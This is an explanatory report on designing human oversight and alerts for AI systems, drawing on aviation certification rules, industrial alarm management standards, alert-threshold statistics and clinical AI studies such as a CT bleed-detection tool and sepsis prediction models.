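EASA's clearest safeguard is a limit on where applicants can use machine learning. For aircraft, it will initially accept no machine-learning components at the two most demanding development assurance levels, A and B, which apply where an error could contribute to catastrophic or hazardous failures. For models that learn from unlabelled data, it will accept only level D, which is much less critical. Article 14 has no comparable limit, so a provider can rely on human oversight for a system whose errors could kill people.

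### From guidance to binding rules

EASA's 2023 AI roadmap says the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for novel designs. EASA is still preparing its general rules and published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Aviation falls under Section B of Annex I to the EU AI Act, so the proposal contains detailed specifications in response to the part of the Act that includes Article 14, as EASA explains in its summary.

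Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, including assurance, human factors and ethics, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA would at first limit how critical the AI's functions may be and would bar safety-related AI from learning in service. That ban would help make the AI predictable, because the model would change only when someone installed an update.

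The consultation on NPA 2025-07 was to last three months. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still describes the NPA as a proposal. EASA says that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It also lists a new Level 0, for AI that processes information but doesn't interact directly with users and isn't linked to decisions.

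On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit logic or knowledge). Comments closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under the roadmap.

Pilots' organisations object to the direction of some of this work. The international federation of pilots' associations, IFALPA (2025), argues in a joint paper with the European Cockpit Association that AI must support pilots and not replace them, and that people must keep full control. That position is hard to reconcile with Level 3, or with a virtual co-pilot that would let one person do the work of two. Pilots have jobs at stake, but they also know from experience what a second person in the cockpit notices. For companies, the main concern seems to be cost. Digital Watch's *EU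 aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports worries that compliance could slow development and require significant investment, especially from firms with limited resources.

### Taking over from the automation

A crew with all the right controls can still fail if it has to take over a problem from the automation too suddenly. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had been monitoring a steady cruise, now had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings while working out what had failed. They did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

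Automation can also hide a growing problem until it is almost too late. In 1985, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power at 41,000 feet. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by correcting harder and harder as the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

Designers therefore have to plan what happens before the disconnection as well as during it. The European autopilot rule, CS 25.1329, limits the jolt that a disconnection may cause and requires a distinctive warning. EASA's guidance on CS 25.1302 adds that automation should inform the crew when it approaches the limit of its authority or cannot perform as selected. On the 747, such a message could have alerted the crew that the autopilot was nearing the limit of the correction it could make.

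Deciding when to hand over is harder with a learned model because it can be confident and wrong, so its confidence should not be the only trigger. Checks on the operating domain, an independent monitor or the radiologist can also trigger a handover.

The best way to disconnect an AI tool depends on the reason. Suppose a tool has moved three flagged scans to the front of a radiologist's queue of 12 when its server fails at night. The flags are probably still sound, so it would be better to keep the current order and add new scans at the end. If the software immediately restored the order of arrival, a flagged scan might drop to eleventh place and wait 30 minutes while the radiologist read the ten before it. But if the radiologist presses the stop button because the flags look wrong, the software should remove them all at once, since removing them gradually would prolong the fault.

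The person taking over also needs to know what the automation was doing and what remains to be done. EASA's guidance on CS 25.1302 calls for displays of the system's current state, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. For failures, the 2024 paper adds the cause, the effect on the output, possible workarounds and the expected repair time. When the CT tool's server fails, the screen could show:

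> The CT tool stopped at 02:40 because its server failed. It has not analysed the last 4 scans. The 3 flags in the queue are from before the failure. New scans will appear in order of arrival. The repair is expected at 04:00.

A handover from an AI agent needs to be even more exact because the agent may stop halfway through a task. If an overseer halts an agent that is paying 30 invoices, the screen should show, from the bank's records, that 18 payments have gone through, 11 have not started and one is unconfirmed. If the screen leaves out the unconfirmed payment, the overseer might pay that invoice twice.

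## Deciding which events should raise an alert

The screens described so far help a radiologist who is looking at them. To reach one who is on the phone or reading another scan, the CT tool needs an alert, a signal meant to draw the overseer's attention. Each alert also interrupts other work, so the provider has to decide which events justify one.

When computers replaced panels of lamps, refineries and chemical plants also had to decide which events should raise an alarm. A new lamp cost money and took up space, but engineers could add software alarms for almost nothing, and many plants ended up with more alarms than their operators could use. Alarm management is the practice of choosing which alarms a plant needs and keeping them useful.

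Three closely related documents describe it. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, first published its guide 191 in 1999. The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued an American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, and the IEC adapted it into the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014.

### The test for an alarm

An alarm under ISA-18.2 tells the operator about an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response", as ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) quotes the definition. A message that a pump has started on schedule fails this test because nothing is abnormal. If a pump breaks and its spare takes over, the repair may be able to wait until next week, so it belongs on the maintenance list. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds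 that operators need a defined response to each alarm and enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse, in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*

Signals that fail the test can still be useful. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) covers alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms. It uses "alert" only for signals that don't qualify as alarms, whereas in the word's wider sense an alarm is one kind of alert.

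### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. The unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products kept running while those around it shut down. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, liquid hydrocarbon kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The control system showed the valve as open, the reverse of the error at Three Mile Island. When the vessel filled, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

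HSE found that the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can work out which alarms matter when they arrive that fast. But fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion, because HSE also blames poor maintenance, displays without an overview of the process, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

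A research report for HSE concluded in 1998 that the problems at Texaco were widespread in industry and preventable, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. That September, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. HPOG, an oil and gas group concerned with human performance, says that operators there had routinely ignored alarms. The plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day, and one incident set off 8,500.

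### The alarm life cycle

ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 organise alarm management as a cycle that continues for as long as the plant runs. The cycle starts with an alarm philosophy, a document that sets a site's rules before anyone discusses particular alarms. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) lists what the document contains, including people's responsibilities, the method for setting priorities, and the rules for training and for changing alarms. Sites without a clear philosophy tend to give a cause and its effects separate alarms of similar priority, according to IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). In a hospital, one faulty scanner could set off separate alarms for blurred images, failed input checks and a growing queue.

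The next stage, identification, collects candidate alarms from sources such as hazard studies and design reviews. IEC does not prescribe a method. An AI provider could start from its hazard-related use scenarios, since each describes a moment when a signal might help.

Alarm rationalisation then checks whether each candidate is justified. A team from several disciplines asks whether anyone needs the alarm, what that person should do, what happens if nobody responds, how much time there is to respond, and what priority the alarm should therefore have. The team removes candidates that fail and records its reasons for keeping the rest. The records matter because, as the IChemE Safety Centre notes, it is often unclear at existing plants why an alarm exists.

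During detailed design, engineers choose settings that stop an alarm from switching on and off repeatedly. A temperature alarm might sound at 100°C but clear only below 97°C, so it stays on while the temperature hovers around 100°C. Staff then install and test the alarms, and operators learn the response to each one. In operation, operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time and then restores it. A radiologist who knew that one scanner was causing false flags could shelve that scanner's flags for an hour instead of turning off all notifications and forgetting to turn them back on. The scans would still be in the ordinary queue. Maintenance staff also test alarms periodically, because an alarm that rarely sounds can fail unnoticed.

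Monitoring means measuring how the alarms perform. ISA distinguishes it from assessment, which compares the measurements with the site's goals, and from audit, which also examines whether people's working practices are effective. Bacidore's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms* quotes Nicholas Sands, co-chair of ISA's alarm committee, as saying that "an unmonitored alarm system is almost always broken." Even a well-designed system can perform badly once it is in use, or deteriorate as sensors and conditions change.

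Management of change requires someone to review and approve each modification to an alarm before it takes effect. For a learned system, the review has to cover new model versions as well as changes to alarm settings.

A site with an existing alarm system can start with monitoring or an audit, according to IChemE (2021), and an AI provider whose product is already in use could do the same with its logs. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests applying proposed changes to the past month or year of alarms to see how the totals would have differed. The provider could use this method to count the alerts radiologists would have received, but not to learn how they would have responded.

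### How many alarms one person can handle

| Measure | Usual target |
|---|---|
| Average rate for one operator | About 6 an hour is very likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most an operator can manage |
| Alarm flood | Begins above 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ends below 5 in 10 minutes |
| Time spent in flood | Less than 1% |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

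The average rates come from Process Online's *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2*, which bases them on at least 30 days of data. The other figures come from the IChemE Safety Centre, which used ISA-18.2-2016 and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) is still the current edition, although ISA has begun work on another. The IEC describes the technical changes in its 2022 edition as minor, so the figures should hold there too. It presents its priority split only as an example. EEMUA's fourth edition, from November 2024, is a larger revision. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that EEMUA updated and restructured the guide, so sites that follow it should take their targets from the new edition rather than older summaries.

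The evidence behind these numbers is modest. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) reported on a survey of alarm management in chemical and power plants, carried out for HSE, and EEMUA drew heavily on that research for its first edition. According to Emerson, which sells control systems, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the average rate by saying that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading recover. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish the rate at which operators begin to fail. At the Australian plant, operators had come to ignore the alarms. Even the lower end of the usual range there was 300 a day, which Process Online lists as the most one operating position can manage.

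The IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to calibrate the targets to their own situation, and an AI provider can use the ten-minute reasoning to do so. In the CT tool's time budget, a correct flag takes a radiologist 8 minutes and a false one takes 3. Half the flags are false, so the average is 5.5 minutes. Six flags an hour would take 33 minutes. Twelve an hour, the "manageable" rate for a refinery, would take 66 minutes, so a radiologist could not keep up.

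The tool's 180 flags a week average about one an hour, but the worst hour could bring many more. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful. For a hospital, the equivalent of an upset could be the night after a major road accident.

The radiologist may also receive alerts from other programs, and the CT tool's provider cannot count those. IEC 62682 covers all the alarms that reach an operator through the control system, whichever equipment they come from. In a hospital, only the deployer can count the alerts from every program. According to DIN, the draft European oversight standard includes a clause on notifications that the deployer sets up, which would be a sensible place to specify the total.

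### Rationalising six candidate alerts

Suppose the provider's developers propose six pop-up messages for the radiologist's screen. The rationalisation team sets priorities by how serious the consequence is and how soon it would follow. These are the two factors in EEMUA's appendix on prioritisation.

| Candidate | Cause | Consequence if nobody responds | Response | Time available | Priority | Result |
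|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected bleed | The score is above the threshold. | Late treatment, brain damage or death | Read the scan now, then call the emergency team or dismiss the flag. | 52 minutes from the scan to start reading | High | Alarm for the radiologist |
| Low confidence | The score is just below the threshold. | A faint bleed may go unnoticed. | Read the scan, which the radiologist will do anyway. | Until the ordinary reading | None | Log entry, and a note on the scan's own screen |
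| Unfamiliar scanner | The hospital has connected a model that the provider has not tested. | The tool withholds its results, so bleeds on these scans get no priority. | The imaging manager asks the provider to test the scanner. | Days | None | Log entry, and one task for the manager |
| Falling weekly hit rate | The patients or scanners have changed, or an update is faulty. | The tool misses more bleeds for weeks or months. | Senior radiologists audit more scans and may suspend the tool. | Weeks | None | Monthly report |
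| Model update | The hospital has activated a new version. | Radiologists rely on what they learned about the old one. | Read the summary of changes. | Until the next shift | None | Log entry, and a notice at the start of the shift |
| Failed input check | Images are missing from the scan. | The tool gives no result, and the radiologist may lack the images too. | The radiographer sends the images again or repeats the scan. | About 10 minutes, while the patient is still there | Medium | Alarm for the radiographer |

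Only the suspected bleed remains an alarm for the radiologist. The radiologist reads every scan eventually, but the alarm is justified because this one needs to be read now. The 52 minutes are the 60-minute limit minus the time needed to read the scan and make the call.

The failed input check also passes the test, but the developers had proposed alerting the radiologist, who can do little about missing images. The alert should go to the radiographer, who can fix the problem before the patient leaves. If a scan fails because the patient is a child, there is nothing to fix, and the status "not analysed" is enough. The team should therefore decide separately for each input check whether it needs an alert and who should receive it.

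The main danger with the unfamiliar scanner is repeated alerts. If it produced 150 scans a week, a message on each would add 150 alerts with a single cause, almost as many as the 180 flags. A single task assigned to the imaging manager would cover all of them.

The model update is planned, so it is not an abnormal condition, but a version change that the hospital had not approved would be. Someone could respond by restoring the old version, and delay would matter. The developers had not proposed an alarm for unapproved changes, and the team should add one for whoever administers the software.

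All of the radiologist's alarms are now high priority, compared with the usual 5%. In a plant, the IChemE Safety Centre would take this as a sign that the plant is grossly unsafe or that its alarms are wrongly prioritized. But a refinery has many kinds of alarm of varying seriousness, while the CT tool has only one, for a possible bleed, so demoting most flags to meet the 5% target would be arbitrary. The provider could instead rank flagged scans by the time left, putting one that has waited 40 minutes ahead of one that has waited five.

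Even a well-chosen alarm is a weak safeguard on its own. According to HSE's *Control systems*, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best, even with exceptional care over design, instructions and training. These are planning figures for industrial plants, not measurements of radiologists, but if one in ten applied to the CT tool, 9 of the 90 correctly flagged bleeds each week would get a wrong or late response. The rule that moves any scan to the top of the queue after 45 minutes would help with flags nobody had opened, but not with those someone had wrongly dismissed.

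### Where the method strains

AI warnings, like the low-confidence message, often don't call for a specific response. A radiologist who learns that the tool is unsure can only look at the scan again, whereas a plant operator who hears a high-pressure alarm can open a particular valve. The provider can try to define a more specific response. Suppose the hospital has a second radiologist read the 60 scans a week that score just below the threshold, which takes three hours. The software can send those scans to the second radiologist automatically, so nobody needs an alert. If the provider cannot define any response, it should show the uncertainty when the radiologist opens the scan and not interrupt anyone.

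AI alerts also lack a reliable sign that the problem is over. HPOG says operators should know when the situation has returned to normal. In a plant, they can usually tell from the pressure reading, but an AI's flag on a scan disappears when the radiologist dismisses it, whether or not the patient has a bleed.

The method works least well for failures that develop across many cases. The weekly audit of 100 unflagged scans finds so few missed bleeds that a weekly alarm would mostly be set off by chance. A monthly report is better, provided that it has the features of a useful alarm: a limit, a defined response and a named person who must act. For example, senior radiologists might have to investigate whenever four weeks of audits find 10 or more missed bleeds. If the tool had not changed, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every three years. If its misses doubled, each four-week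 period would have only about an even chance of triggering one. Auditing more scans would make the limit more sensitive but would take more reading time.

### Approval requests from AI agents

Many AI agents stop before certain actions and ask a person for approval. These requests interrupt the person just as an alarm does, so a provider can apply the same test to them.

Suppose an agent pays 30 invoices in an hour and asks for approval three times per invoice: before opening it, before looking up the supplier and before paying. That makes 90 requests an hour, more than seven times the rate a plant operator is supposed to be able to manage. It also averages 15 every ten minutes, which would count as a flood. Most of these requests clearly fail the test. Opening an invoice, for example, is a normal part of the agent's job, and the overseer has no particular reason to refuse.

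A rationalisation team could turn the requests to open invoices and look up suppliers into log entries. It could allow payments that match an order and go to a known account, subject to a fixed limit, and list them in a daily report. The system would still ask the overseer about a supplier whose bank details have changed since the last payment, because the change could be fraud, the company might never recover the money, and the overseer can phone the supplier on a number already on file to check. If two of the 30 invoices had new bank details, the overseer would receive two requests instead of 90.

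An agent does nothing while it waits for approval. This is safer than an unanswered plant alarm, where the plant keeps running and the danger may grow, but the stalled work puts pressure on the overseer to approve quickly.

Agents also need a different default from alarm management, where an event gets no alarm until someone justifies one. An agent's most dangerous actions may be those nobody has reviewed, so the software should block them or ask for approval until the team has considered them. Individually harmless actions can also add up. For example, an agent could make many payments below the limit, so the provider should cap the total as well.

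A request for approval must include information that could give the overseer a reason to refuse. "Allow this payment?" includes none, so a better request would show the amount, the old and new account numbers, and the source of the change, all taken from the company's records rather than from the agent's own description.

If overseers approve every request of a certain type, the requests may be harmless, in which case the team should remove them. But the overseers may also have stopped reading, and then removing the requests would take away a safeguard that needs fixing. The approval rate would be the same in both cases, so the provider needs other evidence, such as how long people take to answer. For example, an overseer who approves a supplier's new bank details two seconds after the request appears has not had time to phone the supplier and confirm them.

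## Setting alert thresholds when outputs are uncertain

Once a provider has decided that a suspected bleed should trigger an alarm, it has to decide how suspicious a scan must look to trigger one. A plant engineer can often set an alarm limit by working back from the pressure at which a vessel becomes unsafe, but the CT tool's score has no equivalent danger point. Wherever the provider sets the threshold, some healthy scans will score above it and some bleeds below it.

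### From a score to a flag

Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime work on radar, describes this kind of decision. A radar operator had to judge whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise, and could be right or wrong in two ways. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies the same scheme to airport screeners. For the CT tool, the four outcomes are:

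| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed | Hit | Miss |
| No bleed | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Scans with bleeds tend to get high scores and healthy scans low ones, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits and some correct rejections into false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Only a better model, or better images, can separate the two groups further. The area under the curve (AUC) is a common measure of that separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

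The provider of the CT tool might consider three thresholds for the hospital's 1,000 weekly scans, 100 of which show a bleed:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | Correct | False | Unflagged bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 78% | 293 | 95 | 198 | 5 |
| Current | 90% | 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Strict | 70% | 99% | 79 | 70 | 9 | 30 |

With the strict threshold, 89% of the flags are correct, compared with 50% now, but three times as many bleeds go unflagged.

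### Why the same tool gives worse flags where bleeds are rare

The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity and on the prevalence, the share of scans that show a bleed:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a clinic installs the CT tool with its current threshold, and only 1% of the clinic's scans show a bleed. Among 1,000 scans, the tool flags 9 of the 10 with bleeds and 99 of the 990 without. Only 9 of the 108 flags (about 8%) are correct, even though the tool distinguishes bleeds from healthy scans as well as it did in the hospital.

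Commercial tools are somewhat better than this example but have the same problem. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites sensitivities of 92% to 98.1% and specificities of 89.7% to 96% in clinical use. One tool, VeriScout, has 92% sensitivity and 96% specificity, yet only about 19% of its flags would be correct at the clinic. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* puts the PPV of such tools at 49.6% to 60.8% in unselected emergency patients.

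Prevalence can also differ widely within one hospital. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35% of inpatient head scans and 6.5% of emergency scans at Stanford showed a bleed. At those rates, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a PPV of 83% for inpatients and 38% for emergency patients. A radiologist used to the tool's inpatient alerts should therefore trust its emergency alerts less.

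Providers should state the prevalence whenever they quote a positive predictive value (PPV). *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* reports a PPV of 92% for a stroke tool in a group where two-thirds of the patients had a blocked artery. At a prevalence of 30%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 71.5%.

### Choosing a threshold from costs and time

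If the tool leaves a scan unflagged, the expected cost is the probability of a bleed, *p*, times the cost of an unflagged bleed. If the tool flags the scan, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false flag. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

*p* > cost of a false flag ÷ (cost of a false flag + cost of an unflagged bleed)

If an unflagged bleed is nine times as bad as a false flag, the tool should flag every scan with at least a 10% chance of a bleed. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 10% of scans scored 0.10 have a bleed.

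The provider can also add up the errors at each threshold, weighted by how bad they are. If a false flag counts as 1 and an unflagged bleed as 9, the hospital's weekly total is 243 for the loose threshold, 180 for the current one and 279 for the strict one. The current threshold has the lowest total as long as an unflagged bleed is between about 4 and 22 times as bad as a false flag, so the clinicians don't have to agree on an exact ratio. At the clinic, though, the strict threshold has a lower total than the current one, 37 compared with 108. Bleeds are rare there, so moving from the strict threshold to the current one would add about 45 false flags for each extra bleed caught.

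The harm from a missed bleed or a false flag depends on what people do with the output. The hospital's radiologists read every scan, so an unflagged bleed is read later and perhaps less carefully. If the hospital stopped reading unflagged scans, missed bleeds would do far more harm, and the threshold would have to be much looser. A false flag takes up radiologists' time and puts a healthy patient ahead of others. A study summarised in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that radiologists took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer over scans with false-positive results. For the CT tool's 90 false flags, that would come to nearly two hours a week.

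The provider then has to check that the hospital has time for the flags:

number of flags × minutes per flag ≤ minutes available

Suppose the radiologists can spend at most 10 hours a week reading scans out of turn, which is enough for 200 flags at three minutes each. The current threshold takes nine hours, and the loose one would take almost 15. If the doctors decided that an unflagged bleed was 30 times as bad as a false flag, the loose threshold would do the least harm overall, but the hospital would need more radiologists to use it. The provider also has to check that the alarm rate in the busiest hours stays within the limits discussed earlier.

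A single factory setting is unlikely to suit every site. Strigini and Gadala suggest letting users adjust the threshold within constraints, because the best balance of misses and false alarms may vary between users. For the CT tool, letting the hospital choose from a few settings the provider has tested would be safer than letting a trainee raise the threshold during a busy night.

### What IEC 60601-1-8 says about false alarms

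The calculation assumes that radiologists respond equally well to a correct flag however many false ones they have seen. Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for when people respond less often or more slowly because earlier alarms were false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* links this effect to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. People who receive hundreds of false alarms may stop trusting the alarm, even if each one seems minor compared with a missed emergency.

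IEC 60601-1-8 is the international standard for alarms in medical electrical equipment such as patient monitors. Its introduction (IEC, *Medical electrical equipment*, 2020) gives the large number of false-positive alarms as the leading reason people disable alarm signals. In an amendment the same year, IEC defined alarm fatigue as a situation in which frequent alarm signals desensitise an operator, and a nuisance alarm signal as one that a panel of experts would agree does more harm than good.

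Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect overlap but call for different remedies. Alarm fatigue, as IEC defines it, comes from frequent signals, even if all of them are true, so the remedy is fewer signals. Reducing the cry-wolf effect requires a higher positive predictive value (PPV), because the effect comes from the share of signals that are false.

The standard helps less with choosing a threshold. It explicitly does not specify which circumstances should trigger an alarm or what priority an alarm should have. Its annex, *A.1 General guidance*, recommends aiming for close to 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity, which does not resolve the trade-off between them. The annex also suggests delaying an alarm briefly to confirm that the condition persists. This suits a heart monitor, because a patient's movement may disturb the signal for only a second. A delay wouldn't help the CT tool, because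 the scan doesn't change and the tool would give it the same score.

### Evidence that false alarms weaken the response

Hospital staff often report alarm fatigue. In one study covered by the 2026 review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* cites estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms in intensive care are false or clinically insignificant. These figures suggest a serious problem, but they don't measure how much alarm fatigue worsens the response to a real emergency.

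Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, timed how quickly staff responded to monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The monitors produced 396,011 alarms in two months, and about 85% were technical, such as those caused by a loose sensor. Staff confirmed the most serious alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less serious ones after 132 seconds. When the number of alarms rose by 128 an hour, the median response slowed by one second for the most serious alarms and by about 27 seconds for the others. Staff seem to have prioritized the most serious alarms. One nurse compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf", but the researchers could not tell which alarms were false, so their timings show the effect of alarm volume rather than of false alarms.

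In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a flying task while a display warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. As the warnings became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less, and their flying improved. One explanation is that ignoring warnings left them more attention for the controls. In *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, a study of airport screeners, Huegli (2021) likewise notes that compliance with an alarm depends on its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct.

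A false alarm can also do harm when people take it seriously. The Swiss security research centre CASRA tested 112 trained screeners with software that highlights possible explosives in X-ray images of bags. *Effects of False Alarms and Miscues of Explosive Detection Systems* (2025) reports that screeners found fewer knives when the software had falsely highlighted another part of the image. A radiologist who examines a false mark on one side of the head could similarly overlook a bleed on the other. A provider that counted only the time spent on each false flag would underestimate the harm false alarms do.

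The main counterexample to the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert, which suggests that they were watching the traffic themselves. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) describes mixed results for drivers. Studies have repeatedly found a cry-wolf effect, but in some simulator studies warnings shortened braking times even with false-alarm rates above 20%.

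The cry-wolf effect is therefore a real risk, but a low PPV does not always produce it. Radiologists may be less prone to it than pilots with a cockpit warning, because they can check a flag by looking at the scan. But the effect need not be large to change the best threshold. Strigini and Gadala warn that making an alarm more sensitive can make users' decisions less sensitive. If radiologists responded properly to 95% of correct flags under the CT tool's strict threshold, about 67 bleeds a week would get a prompt response. Under the current threshold, they would have to respond properly to at least 74% of correct flags to do as well. The provider needs to measure the actual percentage, because it cannot be calculated from the tool's accuracy.

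### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to treat the later doctors recognise it, so many hospitals use software to predict it. The health-records company Epic released a widely used prediction model in 2018. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues, who were outside the company, published a test of the model on their own patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, at the standard threshold, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and about seven of every eight alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%).

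Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was in use at 731 hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's PPV was 13% to 26%, depending on the site, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version was clearly better, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged still did not develop sepsis.

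The differences in PPV between sites reflect how common sepsis was at each. The model separated patients with and without sepsis better at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUC 0.92) than at Oregon Health & Science University (AUC 0.85). But its PPV was lower at MetroHealth (20% against 26%) because sepsis occurred in 1.8% of visits there, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

The threshold did not carry over between sites either. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each site had tuned the model on its own past patients. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

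These PPVs count each visit once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. When each score is counted separately, hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap, with a PPV of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Staff experience individual alerts, so providers of systems that score the same case repeatedly should report PPV per alert as well as per case.

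Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce their number. This would not make the remaining alerts more accurate, so it addresses alarm fatigue more than the cry-wolf effect. They suggest having a nurse or a team check which alerts are real, or using the score to put patients on a watchlist. Over a whole hospital stay, the system produced only four to eight alerts per case, which may be tolerable for a list that staff review once a shift but not for a signal that interrupts them. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

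### Errors that trigger no alert

Changing the threshold helps only with errors whose scores are close to it. If the CT tool mistakes a thin bleed for bone and gives the scan a score of 0.02, the provider could catch it only by flagging every scan that scores 0.02 or more, which might include most of the healthy ones. This is a silent confident error because the tool's score doesn't distinguish the scan from a clear one.

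A provider can add a second detector that flags doubtful outputs, such as another model that reads the same scan. Suppose it flags 60 of the CT tool's 100 wrong outputs each week, along with 90 of the 900 right ones.

| | Marked doubtful | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Tool right | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The detector's own PPV is 40%, and checking its 150 marks takes seven and a half hours. Just under 5% of the 850 unmarked outputs are wrong, compared with 10% of all outputs. But radiologists may now look less carefully at the unmarked outputs, which still include 40 errors.

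The overall catch rate also doesn't show which errors the detector finds. The tool's 100 wrong outputs consist of 90 false flags and 10 missed bleeds. A detector that caught 60 false flags and no missed bleeds would have the same 60% catch rate as one that caught 54 false flags and 6 missed bleeds, but it would be far less useful. The provider should report separate catch rates for false flags and missed bleeds. Detectors for unfair decisions also leave some errors undetected.

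Fang and colleagues built a detector of this kind. They trained five models to find bleeds on head scans and compared their answers with those of a commercial tool on 2,919 scans. The tool was wrong on 592 scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of these, but also on 848 scans that it had read correctly. All five models agreed with the tool on the other 138 scans it got wrong. The paper's totals imply that 117 of these were bleeds the tool had missed. Most of the 138 scans showed either very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding, so they misled all six models. Fang and colleagues warn that complete agreement could give clinicians false confidence.

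The detector needs its own threshold, and prevalence affects that choice too. For scans that the tool had called clear, Fang and colleagues issued a warning only if all five models disagreed. They assumed that a radiologist who reviewed a warning would always reach the right answer. At 30% prevalence, the warnings improved accuracy by 3.4% and led to unnecessary reviews of 1.1% of scans. At 5% prevalence, they improved accuracy by only 0.41%, and unnecessary reviews rose to 1.4% of scans.

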